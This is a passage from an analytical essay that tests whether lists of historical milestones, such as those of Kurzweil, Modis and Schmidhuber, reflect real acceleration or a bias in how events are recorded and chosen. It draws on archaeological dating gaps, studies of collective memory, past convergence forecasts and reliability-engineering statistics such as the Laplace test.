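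The error is largest for things that archaeologists rarely find. If n finds are scattered at random over the time that people have followed a practice, the oldest will date, on average, from 1/(n + 1) of the way through that time. For a practice 300,000 years old, the oldest of five finds would on average be 50,000 years later than the beginning, and the oldest of 99 finds 3,000 years later. The real gap is usually larger, because older traces are less likely to survive.

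Recent discoveries have moved several milestones a long way back.

| Development | Earlier record | Newer record |
|---|---|---|
| Making fire | about 50,000 years ago, France | over 400,000, England (reported in 2025) |
| Fossils of *Homo sapiens* | about 195,000, Ethiopia | about 300,000, Morocco (2017) |
| Cave art on Sulawesi and nearby islands | at least 45,500 (2021) | at least 51,200 (2024), then at least 67,800 (2026) |

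The evidence for making fire comes from Barnham in Suffolk, where a team led by the British Museum found a patch of heated clay, hand axes shattered by heat, and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives sparks when struck with flint. People had used natural fire much earlier. The Barnham find is more than twenty times as old as the canonical milestone for fire-starting techniques.

The ages for cave art are minimums, because researchers date a mineral crust that grew over the painting. Scientific American reports far older pigments, presumably for painting the body, from sites at Mossel Bay in South Africa. These pigments date back as far as 164,000 years.

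The date for *Homo sapiens* also depends on what counts as the beginning. In 2025 a team including Xijun Ni and Chris Stringer reconstructed a crushed skull from Yunxian in China, about a million years old, and argued that our lineage had separated from those of other humans by then. Their claim concerns the split, and the first members of our lineage would not have looked like us.

If rock art on Modis's 2026 list were given its new date of 67,800 years ago, the gap between burial and rock art would shrink from 60,000 years to 32,200. The gap between rock art and the first cities and agriculture would grow from 29,930 years to 57,730, making the later gap longer than the earlier one.

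Late first dates make particular gaps unreliable, but they affect the general slope less. If every first find were only half as old as the milestone it marks, correcting the error would double every date and every gap but leave the ratios between the gaps unchanged. Missing milestones, however, can create a slope where there was none.

Palaeontologists face a version of that second problem when they count how many kinds of organism lived at different times. We know today's animals far better than those of any past period. If a living genus has a single fossil from 50 million years ago, palaeontologists can count it as present ever since, but they can count an extinct genus only between its first and last fossils. In the 1970s David Raup called the resulting bias the pull of the recent, because it makes diversity seem to rise towards the present.

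This bias, known as the pull of the recent, is real but can be small. In 2003 David Jablonski and colleagues checked marine bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. About 95 per cent of the living genera with any fossil record also had fossils from roughly the last five million years, so fossils alone showed that these genera had survived until nearly the present. The bias could explain only about 5 per cent of the apparent increase in bivalve diversity since the dinosaurs died out.

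Nobody has made a comparable check for milestones. Something similar probably affects them, since scholars can recognise an early form of writing or farming by comparing it with what people do now, but they have no living version to compare with a practice that flourished for 10,000 years and then died out.

### Treating missing evidence as absence

A dispute about religion shows the risk of treating the first record of something as its beginning. According to one theory, belief in moralising gods, who care how people treat one another and punish wrongdoing, helped strangers cooperate and so helped large societies form. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) tested the order of events with Seshat, a databank that describes past societies century by century. The data covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years,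 according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. The paper concluded that belief in moralising gods appeared after societies had grown to about a million people, and so couldn't have caused that growth.

*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the original study's data and code. For 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 per cent, the databank listed moralising gods as unknown or suspected unknown. The code counted all of these as absences, which the original paper did not mention.

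Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, and the databank's first record of moralising gods in a region generally dates from the same time as writing or later. In eleven of the twelve regions used for the study's main test, whether people believed in such gods was unknown for every century before that first record. The exception was the middle Yellow River valley in China, which had a known absence. The databank dated moralising gods in Hawaii to the arrival of the Europeans who wrote the beliefs down, although studies of Polynesian tradition indicate that Hawaiians probably believed in such gods well before.

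When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknowns, the result reversed, and belief in the gods appeared before social complexity increased. Their model estimated that the beliefs probably emerged about 960 years before they were first recorded. The result also reversed when they kept the original method but dated each first appearance one century earlier, the smallest step in the data.

One reason the result was so fragile is that moralising gods often arrived with conquerors. The databank recorded a conquered region's population as that of the whole empire, so the Deccan in India, for instance, went from a few thousand people to around 20 million within a century, just before its first recorded moralising god. When Beheim and colleagues dropped the six regions affected by conquest or missionaries, they found no clear difference between the growth of complexity before and after the gods appeared.

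Leaving out the unknowns also has a weakness, because nearly all of the 311 remaining observations record the gods as present. A model fitted to them will give a high probability of moralising gods for almost any society. The 2019 data were too thin to establish the order either way.

*Nature* published the retraction in July 2021, and another journal published a revised version in June 2022, according to an update to Keio University's (2019) press release. The revised paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, uses an expanded database and maintains that correcting the errors does not significantly change the main findings. The historical question is therefore still in dispute, but the retracted analysis had no sound basis for its answer.

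List-makers take the same risk when they date an idea by the first text that contains it, because a new way of recording ideas can make it look as though people had just begun to have them. Modis and Panov's milestones for the age of Buddha come after writing had spread, and their dates would be much the same if people had been having comparable thoughts for 50,000 years.

### Changes too widespread to vanish

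Defenders of era compression can reply that the biggest changes leave too many traces for all of them to disappear. Suppose each trace has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving. An event that left a single trace will almost certainly be lost from the record. With 1,000 independent traces, the chance of losing them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about one in 22,000.

In 2022 Mike Kestemont and colleagues estimated that about 9 per cent of the manuscripts of medieval European tales of chivalry and heroism survive, but about 68 per cent of the tales themselves do, because many existed in several copies. Among volcanic eruptions, evidence of the larger ones survives better, though it also has gaps. *Characterisation of the Quaternary eruption record* (Brown, Crosweller and colleagues, 2014) found that a global database of 1,883 large eruptions was incomplete. *How many explosive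 eruptions are missing from the geologic record?* (Kiyosugi, Connor and colleagues, 2015) found that records of the smaller eruptions in its Japanese data disappear very rapidly with time. In Geology Bites' *Bruce Levell on Bias in the Sedimentary Record*, the geologist compares the rocks to a patchy diary, which would still show when he went on holiday but not what he ate every day.

Farming is the clearest case among the milestones. It left villages, terraces, pollen, charred grain and the bones of domestic animals on several continents, and it changed the genes of wheat, cattle and people. If anyone had farmed on that scale 150,000 years ago, archaeologists would almost certainly know. But they could easily miss a small beginning. At Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee where water preserved the plant remains, archaeologists reported signs of small-scale cultivation from 23,000 years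 ago, some 11,000 years before farming took hold in the region. So the reply works much better for the date when farming became common than for the date when somebody first tried it.

Evidence of industry is equally safe from loss, because industrial soot and metals have reached the polar ice. Erosion could hide many small inventions from before *Homo sapiens*, but it could hardly hide the roughly 1,770 industrial revolutions that a constant pace would require.

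Some much older milestones are secure for other reasons. The rise of oxygen altered the chemistry of rocks around the world. Complex cells can't drop out of the record, since every animal, plant and fungus is made of them. Estimates of when they arose still differ by hundreds of millions of years. But these innovations lasted. A form of early life that flourished for 200 million years and left no descendants might be unknown today.

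The reply is weakest for the milestones between fire and farming. Speech leaves no remains, and most people who buried their dead did so in ground that has since dissolved the bones. Wood survives only by luck, as at Kalambo Falls in Zambia, where waterlogged ground preserved two logs that somebody had shaped to fit together at least 476,000 years ago. Before archaeologists reported them in 2023, few would have expected people to build in wood so early. A whole way of life can also vanish from the record, as it did for anyone who lived only on coasts that are now under the sea. The long wait before farming is probably real, but the few milestones that list-makers place within it are a poor guide to how often people changed the way they lived.

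## Does the date on which history seems to converge move with the observer?

People can forget even well-documented events. Libraries hold thousands of documents from the 1520s, but most non-historians could name little from that decade except the Reformation. Schmidhuber, whose own list has history converging around 2040, suggested in 2006 that such forgetting might explain his list and everyone else's.

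Schmidhuber hypothesizes that individuals and whole societies, including their history books, give equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past. If people remember two or three events for each doubling of age, those events will be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of how long ago they happened, and important events will always seem to be coming faster. He thinks this may be why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

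He also mentions a "similar" rule, in which the memory for everything older than n years shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Taken literally, this would mean that each doubling of age holds half as many events as the one before, and that the gaps between events grow a hundredfold when the ages grow tenfold. On Kurzweil's chart the gaps grow only tenfold, which fits the equal-room rule instead.

To show how the effect might have looked in the past, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. This historian dates European printing to about 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later, and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones are 12, 6 and 3 years, and the dates converge around 1540. The historian would have supported this with other events that seemed important then but that hardly anyone remembers now.

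An unsigned blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), makes much the same argument. It assumes only that list-makers want to cover a very long time and to include something recent to interest their readers. According to the post, someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the preceding century as we list for the twentieth. That is a claim about what people in 1600 thought, so old documents could in principle refute it.

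### What each explanation predicts

On a list drawn up in the year V, with ages that shrink by a constant ratio q, the gap after a milestone in the year t is

gap = (V − t) × (1 − 1/q)

This shrinks to zero when t reaches V, the vantage date. Now suppose instead that history itself speeds up towards a fixed year T. The gaps are

gap = (T − t) × (1 − 1/q)

The formulas differ only in one letter, so we need lists drawn up at different times to tell reliably which is right. If the pattern comes from perspective, someone who repeats the exercise a century later will find that the convergence date has moved by about a century too. If the pattern is real, both list-makers will find the same date, and the later one will also see that the milestones due in the meantime arrived on schedule.

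Perspective would usually put the convergence date slightly after V, because few people count very recent events as milestones. If each gap between milestones is half the previous one, the time from the last milestone to convergence equals the last gap. The imaginary historian's last gap was 24 years, so his convergence date was 24 years after the Reformation. A modern author whose last gap is 30 or 40 years will get a date a few decades ahead.

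### What is known about collective memory

Surveys confirm that people favour recent events. In 2005 James Liu and colleagues published a study in which they asked people in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history. The answers concentrated on the recent past and on politics and war. People named the world wars far more often than anything else, and mentioned science and economics much less than their importance would suggest. The samples agreed surprisingly well, so the bias seems to be widely shared.

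This only partly supports Schmidhuber. A preference for the recent past could take many forms, and his hypothesis requires one that gives equal space to each doubling of age. The people in these surveys also named wars, which hardly feature on Kurzweil's chart. The Second World War may top the answers because it was larger than earlier wars, not just because it was more recent.

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott came closer to separating the event from the observer. In 1985 they asked about 1,400 Americans to name important national or world events of the previous fifty years. People of different ages were looking back at the same half-century, yet they tended to choose events from their own adolescence and early adulthood. Judgements of importance therefore depend on when a person was born, at least over a few decades.

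Cristian Candia and colleagues measured how attention fades in a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. In their model, attention starts in conversation, where it fades quickly, and some of it passes into written and other records, where it fades slowly. Total attention is therefore the sum of two exponential curves. The conversational phase lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies.

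A bias towards the present requires roughly a steep drop followed by a long tail. But over long periods only the slower exponential decay remains, with a constant half-life. Like the steady loss of physical traces, this can't produce a straight line over many powers of ten. To produce one, memory would need many more layers, each fading more slowly than the last, and data covering decades can't show whether it has them.

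Older lists are a more direct test, and at least one doesn't fit. In 725 the English monk Bede divided the history of the world into six ages, following a scheme that went back to Augustine. By his reckoning the first five lasted 1,656, 292, 942, 473 and 589 years, and the sixth, which began with the birth of Christ, had already lasted about 700. These ages don't shrink towards Bede's own time. He took his boundaries, including the Flood, Abraham, David and the exile in Babylon, from scripture rather than from what his contemporaries happened to remember. Still, his list shows that people who divide up all of the past don't inevitably crowd their milestones towards the present.

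### Modis and the memory of great events

Modis took the memory hypothesis seriously before he argued against it. In a 2012 book on the singularity, he wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones, and that there might be no acceleration on a large scale. The story of the woman who wanted Facebook on his list first appeared in the same book, and he says he got the story included over the editor's vehement objections.

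In 2025 Modis quoted that passage and called it partly true, but gave two reasons for keeping his results. First, he argued that a handful of the most important milestones in 700,000 years are likely to remain important as fashions change. Second, his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough that people are unlikely to have forgotten an event as important as these.

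Both replies deal with forgetting, such as a great milestone from 1650 being left out. The Facebook example raised the greater worry of inflation, that a middling milestone from the author's own lifetime has been included. Modis answers that people recognised most milestones at once, as with the internet and AI, and some even in advance, as with nuclear energy. The transistor, which is on his list, is a counterexample. When Bell Laboratories announced it in 1948, the *New York Times* put the news in a column about radio on page 46. Conversely, in July 1969 President Nixon called the week of the first Moon landing the greatest since the Creation, but Modis does not name the landing in his table of milestones.

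### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

The suspicion that Kurzweil's chart always points to the present came up within weeks of his book's publication. Kevin Drum's extension of the chart in Washington Monthly shows why. Drum continued the line to the month before he wrote, which put major inventions about a week apart. The chart measures time backwards from the person drawing it, and each gap is a fairly constant fraction of the age, so something a month old has a gap of a week or two. If Drum had stopped at a year before he wrote, the gap would have been some months, and if he had continued to the previous day, it would have been a few hours. The one-week gap therefore results from how the axis measures time, and the same exercise would give the same answers in any other year.

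Drum joked that the singularity ought to be imminent, when Kurzweil had it 40 years away. Kurzweil rejected any extension of this chart. He would extend a trend on a linear time axis, but only after checking that the technology behind it won't run into limits. He pointed to another of his charts, on how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone. His rule for extending trends is sound, but it means that the milestones can't supply a date. His forecast of 2045 has to rest on his projections of computing power, so a convergence date that moves with the observer wouldn't refute it.

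Kevin Kelly goes further in an essay in The Technium, calling the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential growth. He expects charts drawn in 3006 to show it too. He reproduces drawings by Philip Winston in which a curve seems to become vertical in 30 years' time. Extending the curve by another ten years flattens the part that had looked vertical, and the new end looks vertical instead. Kelly's argument is correct for exponential growth, because if a quantity doubles every ten years, the last decade's growth fills the top half of the chart whenever the chart ends.

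Kurzweil accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but replied that its effects don't. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. The internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape, but it changed many people's lives. He added that his metaphor of a singularity refers to the edge of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, not to a point of infinity. This is a fair defence of his forecast, but it doesn't apply to the milestones, because their spacing follows a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, converges on a particular year.

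Kelly's claim about Benjamin Franklin can be tested on the canonical milestones up to 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but someone else could have drawn the graph.) These include writing, the age of Buddha, the number zero, the Renaissance and the industrial revolution, with gaps between them of 2,470, 997, 901 and 314 years. The chart would have looked much as it does now, but an ordinary straight-line fit of these gaps against their dates reaches zero around 2110, about three centuries after Kelly's "right now".

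This doesn't refute Kelly, because people living around 2000 chose those milestones. If they spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale counted back from their own time, the older milestones will still converge on roughly 2000, however many of the recent ones we delete. We would need to know which milestones somebody in 1800 would have chosen, and we can't learn that by shortening a modern list.

### A century of convergence dates

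At least one earlier writer, the American historian Henry Adams, did make the calculation, in an essay dated 1 January 1909 and later included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that thought moves in each phase at the square of its previous speed, so the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Descartes, from 1600 to 1900. Since it had lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would last about 17.5 years, until 1917, and the Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

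Adams knew that the result depended on when the Mechanical Phase ended. He allowed that it might last another hundred years, and said this would make a negligible difference to the last term, the Ethereal Phase. That phase would still last only four or five years, but would end in about 2025 instead of 1921. He also considered that a physicist might date the end of the Mechanical Phase to around 1870, with the dynamo. By his rule, thought would then have reached its limit in about 1890, nineteen years before he wrote.

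A worse flaw in the arithmetic is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years if one counts in years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The phases also never shrink to nothing, because repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1. Counted in years, later phases would each last a little over a year forever. The sequence ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped there. He offered the calculation as an illustration and left the real values to physicists, but it shows that the feeling of an approaching limit is more than a century old.

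The series of social movements that Lanier described, with its singularity in about 1969, reflects a similar feeling. He remembers a giddy sense of accelerating change from his childhood, and says people were depressed when nothing happened. The series is weak evidence because, by his own account, nobody plotted the dates at the time.

Richard Coren's book *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998) lists thirteen critical transitions, from the Big Bang to digital computing. Modis reprints their ages with a note that the last two, printing and digital computing, are counted from the year 2140, which puts them at 695 and 195 years. On average, each age on the list is about 4.5 times the next. The ratio between printing and computing is 3.6 when both are counted from 2140, in line with the others, but it would be about 10, the largest on the list, if they were counted from 2000. Moving the zero date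 into the future therefore makes the recent entries fit, and it puts the end of Coren's scale 142 years after his book appeared.

Schmidhuber expected the next radical change by 2015 and convergence between 2030 and 2040, because the gaps between breakthroughs in his history of computing were halving. If the halving continues, another breakthrough should come around 2027 or 2028 and one more around 2034.

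| Source of the date | Looking back from | Convergence date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921, or about 2025 | 12, or 116 |
| Social movements, as Lanier recalls them | late 1960s | about 1969 | very few |
| Coren | 1998 | 2140 | 142 |
| Korotayev's fits to Modis's and Panov's lists | about 2000 | 2029 and 2027 | 29 and 27 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2030–2040 | 24–34 |

Most of these dates fall within about 35 years of the vantage date, as they should if perspective creates the pattern. Coren's is the clearest exception, and it suggests that an author's choice of scale can matter as much as the vantage date. But the table is weak evidence. Adams used a different method from the others, and the three modern authors looked back from almost the same moment, so their agreement can't show whether the date moves. People who expect history to converge in 400 years may also be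 less likely to write about it.

Korotayev's dates are also less precise than they look. His formula calculates a convergence date from any single gap by adding 2.054 times the gap's length to the year it began. For the last four canonical gaps, the first of which begins with the Renaissance, this gives 2106, 2032, 2003 and 2042. Older gaps can't narrow the range, because a 1 per cent error in a gap of 10,000 years shifts the result by about two centuries.

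He also does not expect the pace to become infinite. He reads the late 2020s as a turning point, after which the pace of development begins to slow. That is more plausible than a literal singularity, but it makes the formula hard to test. Starting from the internet in 1995, the formula puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. If they fail to appear, that could mean either that the formula has failed or that the slowdown has come a little early.

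### Modis's forecasts

Modis made the most testable predictions, because in 2002 he fitted two curves to the same canonical milestones and published what each implied. One was an exponential, in which the complexity added by each milestone keeps growing by the same factor. The other was the bell-shaped curve he still uses, which is the growth rate of a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The exponential had a confidence level of 30 per cent and the logistic 70 per cent, so the milestones were only weak evidence for choosing between them, although their forecasts were very different.

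The exponential gave gaps between milestones of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.7 years, eventually shrinking to five days. The logistic gave gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis first counted the gaps from 2000, which put the logistic's next milestone in 2038. But in his scheme a gap starts at the previous milestone, which here was the internet in 1995. Counting from 1995 gives the dates in his later papers.

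| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit (2002) | Logistic fit (2002) | Revised logistic fit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2008 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, counted as arrived) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2147 | 2085–2092 |

In a 2020 update, Modis reported that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared, and took this as confirmation that the concept of a singularity was unnecessary. Someone determined to save the exponential could point to three events that fall within a year of the predicted dates: the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

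That defence soon stops working. The exponential's gaps add up to about 25 years, so the whole series, counted from 1995, converges in 2020. (Counting from 2000, as Modis did at first, gives 2025 or 2026.) No one could name an endless series of milestones before the convergence date. A forecast of convergence is vague about the next milestone but requires them at an ever faster rate as the date approaches, and this one failed.

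The logistic did slightly better than the exponential, but not especially well. The AI milestone came in 2023, ten years before the logistic's date of 2033 and fifteen years after the exponential's date of 2008. The second milestone on the logistic has also moved forward by more than a quarter of a century. Modis nevertheless finds his new results largely compatible with the old ones.

Modis's own forecasts also allow a small version of the moving-date test, because he has twice located the peak of the logistic. The 2002 fit put it at milestone number 27.89, which he translated into about 1990, ten years before his vantage date of 2000. The 2025 fits put it about three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. The same interpolation gives about 2015, ten years before that paper. The estimated peak therefore moved about 25 years later in the roughly 25 years between the fits.

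Two points are too few to establish a pattern, and Modis had changed the data in between by leaving out the milestones before fire, revising some dates and adding AI. But a peak would behave this way if it depended on the observer's own date. The same method applied to Coren's transitions put the peak around 1860. Modis called that exceptionally good agreement with his own 1990, given how few transitions Coren had, though he conceded that it must be fortuitous.

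If acceleration continues, the next milestone should come around 2036, since the gaps on Modis's latest list shrink by a factor of about 2.2 on average and the last one was 28 years. His logistic model puts it at 2050 or a little later. Those dates are far enough apart that the next milestone could help distinguish between the two forecasts, provided that people can agree on what counts as one.

### Who decides that a milestone has arrived

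Modis predicted the milestone, and he also chose AI as the event that fulfilled the prediction and dated it to 2023. Few people in 2026 would call AI an absurd choice, but the date is much more debatable. Someone who counted from 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, would get a gap of 17 years instead of 28. That is closer to the 13 years the exponential predicts than to the logistic's 38.

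The descriptions of future milestones are also very broad. In 2020 Modis thought the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He has since counted AI as a milestone on its own and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the next cluster, along with neuroscience and quantum computing. He now expects that cluster around 2050. It is hard to imagine a decade between now and 2060 without a notable achievement in at least one of these fields.

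In a fairer procedure, the forecaster would first write down what would count, how to date it, and how late it could come before the forecast had failed. Other people would then decide what counted, ideally without knowing which date the forecast needed. They would also have to wait, because we judge printing after more than five centuries and AI after three years. Judging every candidate at the same age, say fifty years after it appeared, would remove most of the advantage of recent candidates. It would also delay the judgment of AI until 2073, after every convergence date in the table except Coren's.

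## Which statistical tests can separate real acceleration from selection?

Engineers often use lists of breakdown dates to test whether machines are breaking down more frequently. The same tests work on milestones, but a list of milestones leaves out nearly everything that ever happened, while an engineer's log normally contains every breakdown.

The usual model for such dates is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a certain rate. If the rate is one event per century, every year has about a 1 per cent chance of an event, whatever happened the year before. In the more general version, the rate can change over time, and acceleration means a rising rate.

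Suppose each event also has some chance of ending up on the list, because evidence of it survived and the list-maker chose it. Then

recorded rate = true rate × chance that an event is recorded and chosen

If events follow a Poisson process and each gets onto the list independently of the others, the listed events also form a Poisson process. Its rate at any date is the true rate multiplied by the probability that an event from that date is listed. The probability of any particular set of dates depends only on this product, so histories with the same product produce the same lists equally often, even if their true rates differ.

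For example, suppose a list has one milestone per century in recent times and one per 10,000 years in a remote period. Suppose also that important events now happen once every ten years and that one in ten gets onto the list. At least three accounts of the remote period fit equally well:

| Account | True pace in the remote period | Chance of being listed |
|---|---|---|
| All acceleration | one event per 1,000 years | 1 in 10 |
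| Some of each | one event per 100 years | 1 in 100 |
| All selection | one event per 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |

A longer list would let us measure the recorded rate more precisely, but we would still need information other than the dates to determine which row is right.

### The Laplace test

The dates can at least show whether the recorded rate changed. Lindqvist (2015), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, derives a standard test for this, the Laplace test. If the rate is constant, events are equally likely to fall anywhere in the period of observation, so their average position should be near the middle. If the rate rises, most of them fall late. For n events at times S₁ to Sₙ in a period of length τ, the test statistic is

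W = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ − nτ/2) / (τ√(n/12))

The denominator is the typical size of chance variation in the sum, so at a constant rate W averages 0 and rarely falls outside the range −2 to 2. In Lindqvist's example, a system observed for 20 units of time fails at 5, 12 and 17, which gives a W of 0.40, no sign of a trend. If the observation ends with an event, that event marks the end of the period and doesn't count towards n.

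Modis has not applied this test to his table of fourteen human milestones, but the test requires only his dates. The calculation below, which is not his, covers the period from fire to AI, with the other twelve milestones in between. The middle column gives each milestone's position as a fraction of that period. The last column gives the equivalent fraction when age, counted back from 2026, is measured on a logarithmic scale.

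| Milestone | Position in time | Position in log age |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, language | 0.571 | 0.069 |
| Burial | 0.857 | 0.157 |
| Rock art | 0.943 | 0.232 |
| Cities, agriculture | 0.986 | 0.343 |
| Wheel, writing | 0.992 | 0.392 |
| Classical thought | 0.996 | 0.454 |
| Zero, decimals | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| Renaissance, printing | 0.9993 | 0.584 |
| Industrial revolution | 0.9997 | 0.650 |
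| Modern physics | 0.9998 | 0.700 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 0.9999 | 0.737 |
| Internet | 0.99996 | 0.811 |
| Sum | 11.34 | 5.63 |

With positions written as fractions of the period, τ is 1, and with twelve events √(12/12) is also 1, so W is the sum of the positions minus 6. For the middle column this gives 5.34, close to the maximum of 6. The chance that twelve dates scattered uniformly at random over the period would fall so close to its end is about one in 70 billion, so we can rule out a constant recorded rate.

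For the last column, W is −0.37, an unremarkable value. The minus sign means that the milestones lie slightly towards the old end of the logarithmic scale. The list is therefore also consistent with log-uniform selection.

This second result doesn't favour selection over acceleration, because both could produce the same pattern. Log-uniform dates seen from 2026 have a recorded rate proportional to 1/(2026 − t), as would real hyperbolic growth with a convergence date of 2026. The test only checks whether the dates fit that formula, and even a good fit is weak support for it. Minitab's *What is a trend test?* explains, for the constant-rate case, that failing to reject a simple model doesn't rule out a more complicated one.

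The result also depends on the endpoints. On a logarithmic scale the recent end has no natural limit, because the logarithm of an age keeps falling as the age approaches zero. Measuring ages from 2024, when AI was one year old by Modis's dating, changes the result for the same list from −0.4 to −0.8. Modis also chose fire and AI as milestones, so he set the endpoints as well as the dates between them.

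The more serious problem is that the test assumes independent dates, but he chose the list deliberately. Counted from 2026, each milestone is at least 1.6 times as old as the next, and only about one in 3,400 sets of random log-uniform dates would be that well separated. A list-maker who spaces the entries this evenly will get a W near zero on the log scale almost every time. Events that come in bunches can cause the opposite error, pushing W past 2 when there is no trend. Lindqvist adds that the test can miss a trend that reverses, such as a rate that is high at both ends of the period and low in the middle.

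### What a dozen events can establish

The Laplace test detects a change but doesn't measure it. For that, engineers often use the power-law process. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, gives the expected number of events up to time t as

M(t) = a × t^b

and the rate as a × b × t^(b − 1). The rate is constant if b is 1, rises if b is larger and falls if b is smaller. If r events occur at times t₁ to tᵣ in a period that ends at T, the estimate is

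b = (r − 1) / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tᵣ)]

A dozen events leave a lot of uncertainty in b. NIST's *NHPP power law* lists thirteen event times that a computer generated with b set to 0.4. If the last one marks the end of the period, the other twelve give an estimate of 0.38, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.67, using a formula in ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*. Individual gaps are even less informative. One gap lasts 8,444 units of time and the next only 107, although the underlying rate was falling smoothly throughout.

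Applying the same formulas to Modis's table, with time running forward from the domestication of fire, gives a b of about 14, with an interval from 8 to 25. This confirms the acceleration, but the model fits the table poorly, because a process with that exponent would produce about 0.06 milestones in the 250 years before 2023, and the table has four.

The power law works much better if time runs backwards from 2026. Let the recorded rate be proportional to 1/age^k. A steady pace then has a k of 0 and log-uniform dates have a k of 1. For the twelve milestones between fire and AI, the best-fitting k is 0.97, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 1.1. That is surprisingly precise for so few events, because their ages cover such an enormous range. (The interval assumes independent dates, which these are not.)

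But k is the sum of two exponents. If the true rate of events is proportional to 1/age^x and the chance of an event being listed is proportional to 1/age^y, the rate of listed events is proportional to 1/age^(x + y). In the table, x + y is about 1, which fits pure acceleration (x = 1, y = 0), pure selection (x = 0, y = 1), and anything in between.

Outside evidence can narrow the range of y. The measured loss of ordinary deposits between 1,000 and 40,000 years ago corresponds to a y of nearly 1. For milestones that leave evidence as hard to lose as farming's, the y from lost evidence would be near 0. List-makers' habits could add to either figure.

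### Rating importance without the dates

List-makers' habits alone could produce a k of 1. Suppose an event ten times as old has to be ten times as important to get onto the list, and a tenth as many events meet an importance threshold ten times as high, a common pattern for things like earthquakes and city sizes. An event's chance of being listed is then proportional to one over its age, so the listed dates would be log-uniform even if events happened at a constant rate.

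If this explanation is right, the older milestones on a list should also be far more important than the recent ones. If list-makers instead applied the same standard to every period, old and recent milestones should be about equally important. Importance ratings from judges who don't know the dates could therefore help decide between the two explanations.

Hiding the dates from raters is hard, since everyone knows that the internet came after writing. Researchers could at least hide the purpose of the study, mix the milestones with events that no list-maker chose, and ask narrower questions, such as how many people's daily lives an event changed within ten generations, or how many later techniques would have been impossible without it. Raters could answer some of these questions from short descriptions of obscure developments, such as particular ways of hardening stone or storing grain, without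 recognizing the period.

If the entries after 1800 scored clearly lower than the earlier ones, that would mean list-makers had used a lower standard for recent events. Researchers could then keep only the events that reach a fixed minimum score and see how much of the crowding towards the present remains. This method would test the equal-importance assumption directly, but it can't recover events that left no trace, and raters living today may overrate what they use every day.

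No one seems to have published a blind rating of an era list. The scientists Modis consulted saw his finished list, with its dates, and he reports no scores. He remarks that some of the 128 events in his pool are obviously more important than others, so there were differences in importance to rate.

### Fixing the rules in advance

In medicine and psychology, researchers often publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data. This is called preregistration, and it prevents them from adjusting the method until it gives the result they want.

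A preregistered study of eras would start with a large pool of events that someone else compiled for another purpose. Before fitting anything, the researchers would state how important an event must be to count, whether to date it from its invention or its spread, when to merge events, and which result would count against acceleration. Modis recalls that his 2002 hypothesis, that a single law had been in effect since the beginning of the universe, "followed a first look at an early compilation of milestones". That is a fine way to find a hypothesis, but a second look at much the same history is a weak test of it.

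Modis assembled a pool of events and stated a rule for dating them, but he chose how to group them into canonical milestones only after plotting the data. No one appears to have preregistered a study of eras. Preregistration would answer the charge that researchers picked the points to fit a curve, but it would not remove any bias in the pool of events.

### Refitting over many lists and methods

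Researchers can also run the analysis with every combination of defensible options, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Six choices with three reasonable options each give 3⁶ = 729 versions, and a conclusion deserves trust if it holds in nearly all of them.

The table below does this on a very small scale for Modis's human milestones, using the Laplace test. The first row repeats the results above, and the others change one thing at a time.

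| Version of the list | W against a constant rate | W against log-uniform dates |
|---|---|---|
| As Modis gives it | 5.3 | −0.4 |
| Dates averaged over all 128 events | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| AI dated to 2012 instead of 2023 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| AI left out, internet closes the period | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear energy, transistor, DNA and Sputnik separate | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Industrial revolution closes the period | 4.1 | 0.2 |

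The tests reject a constant rate for all six versions and don't reject log-uniform dates for any of them. The disputed choices about the last two centuries therefore can't explain why the dates crowd toward the present, but a selection habit shared by all six versions still could.

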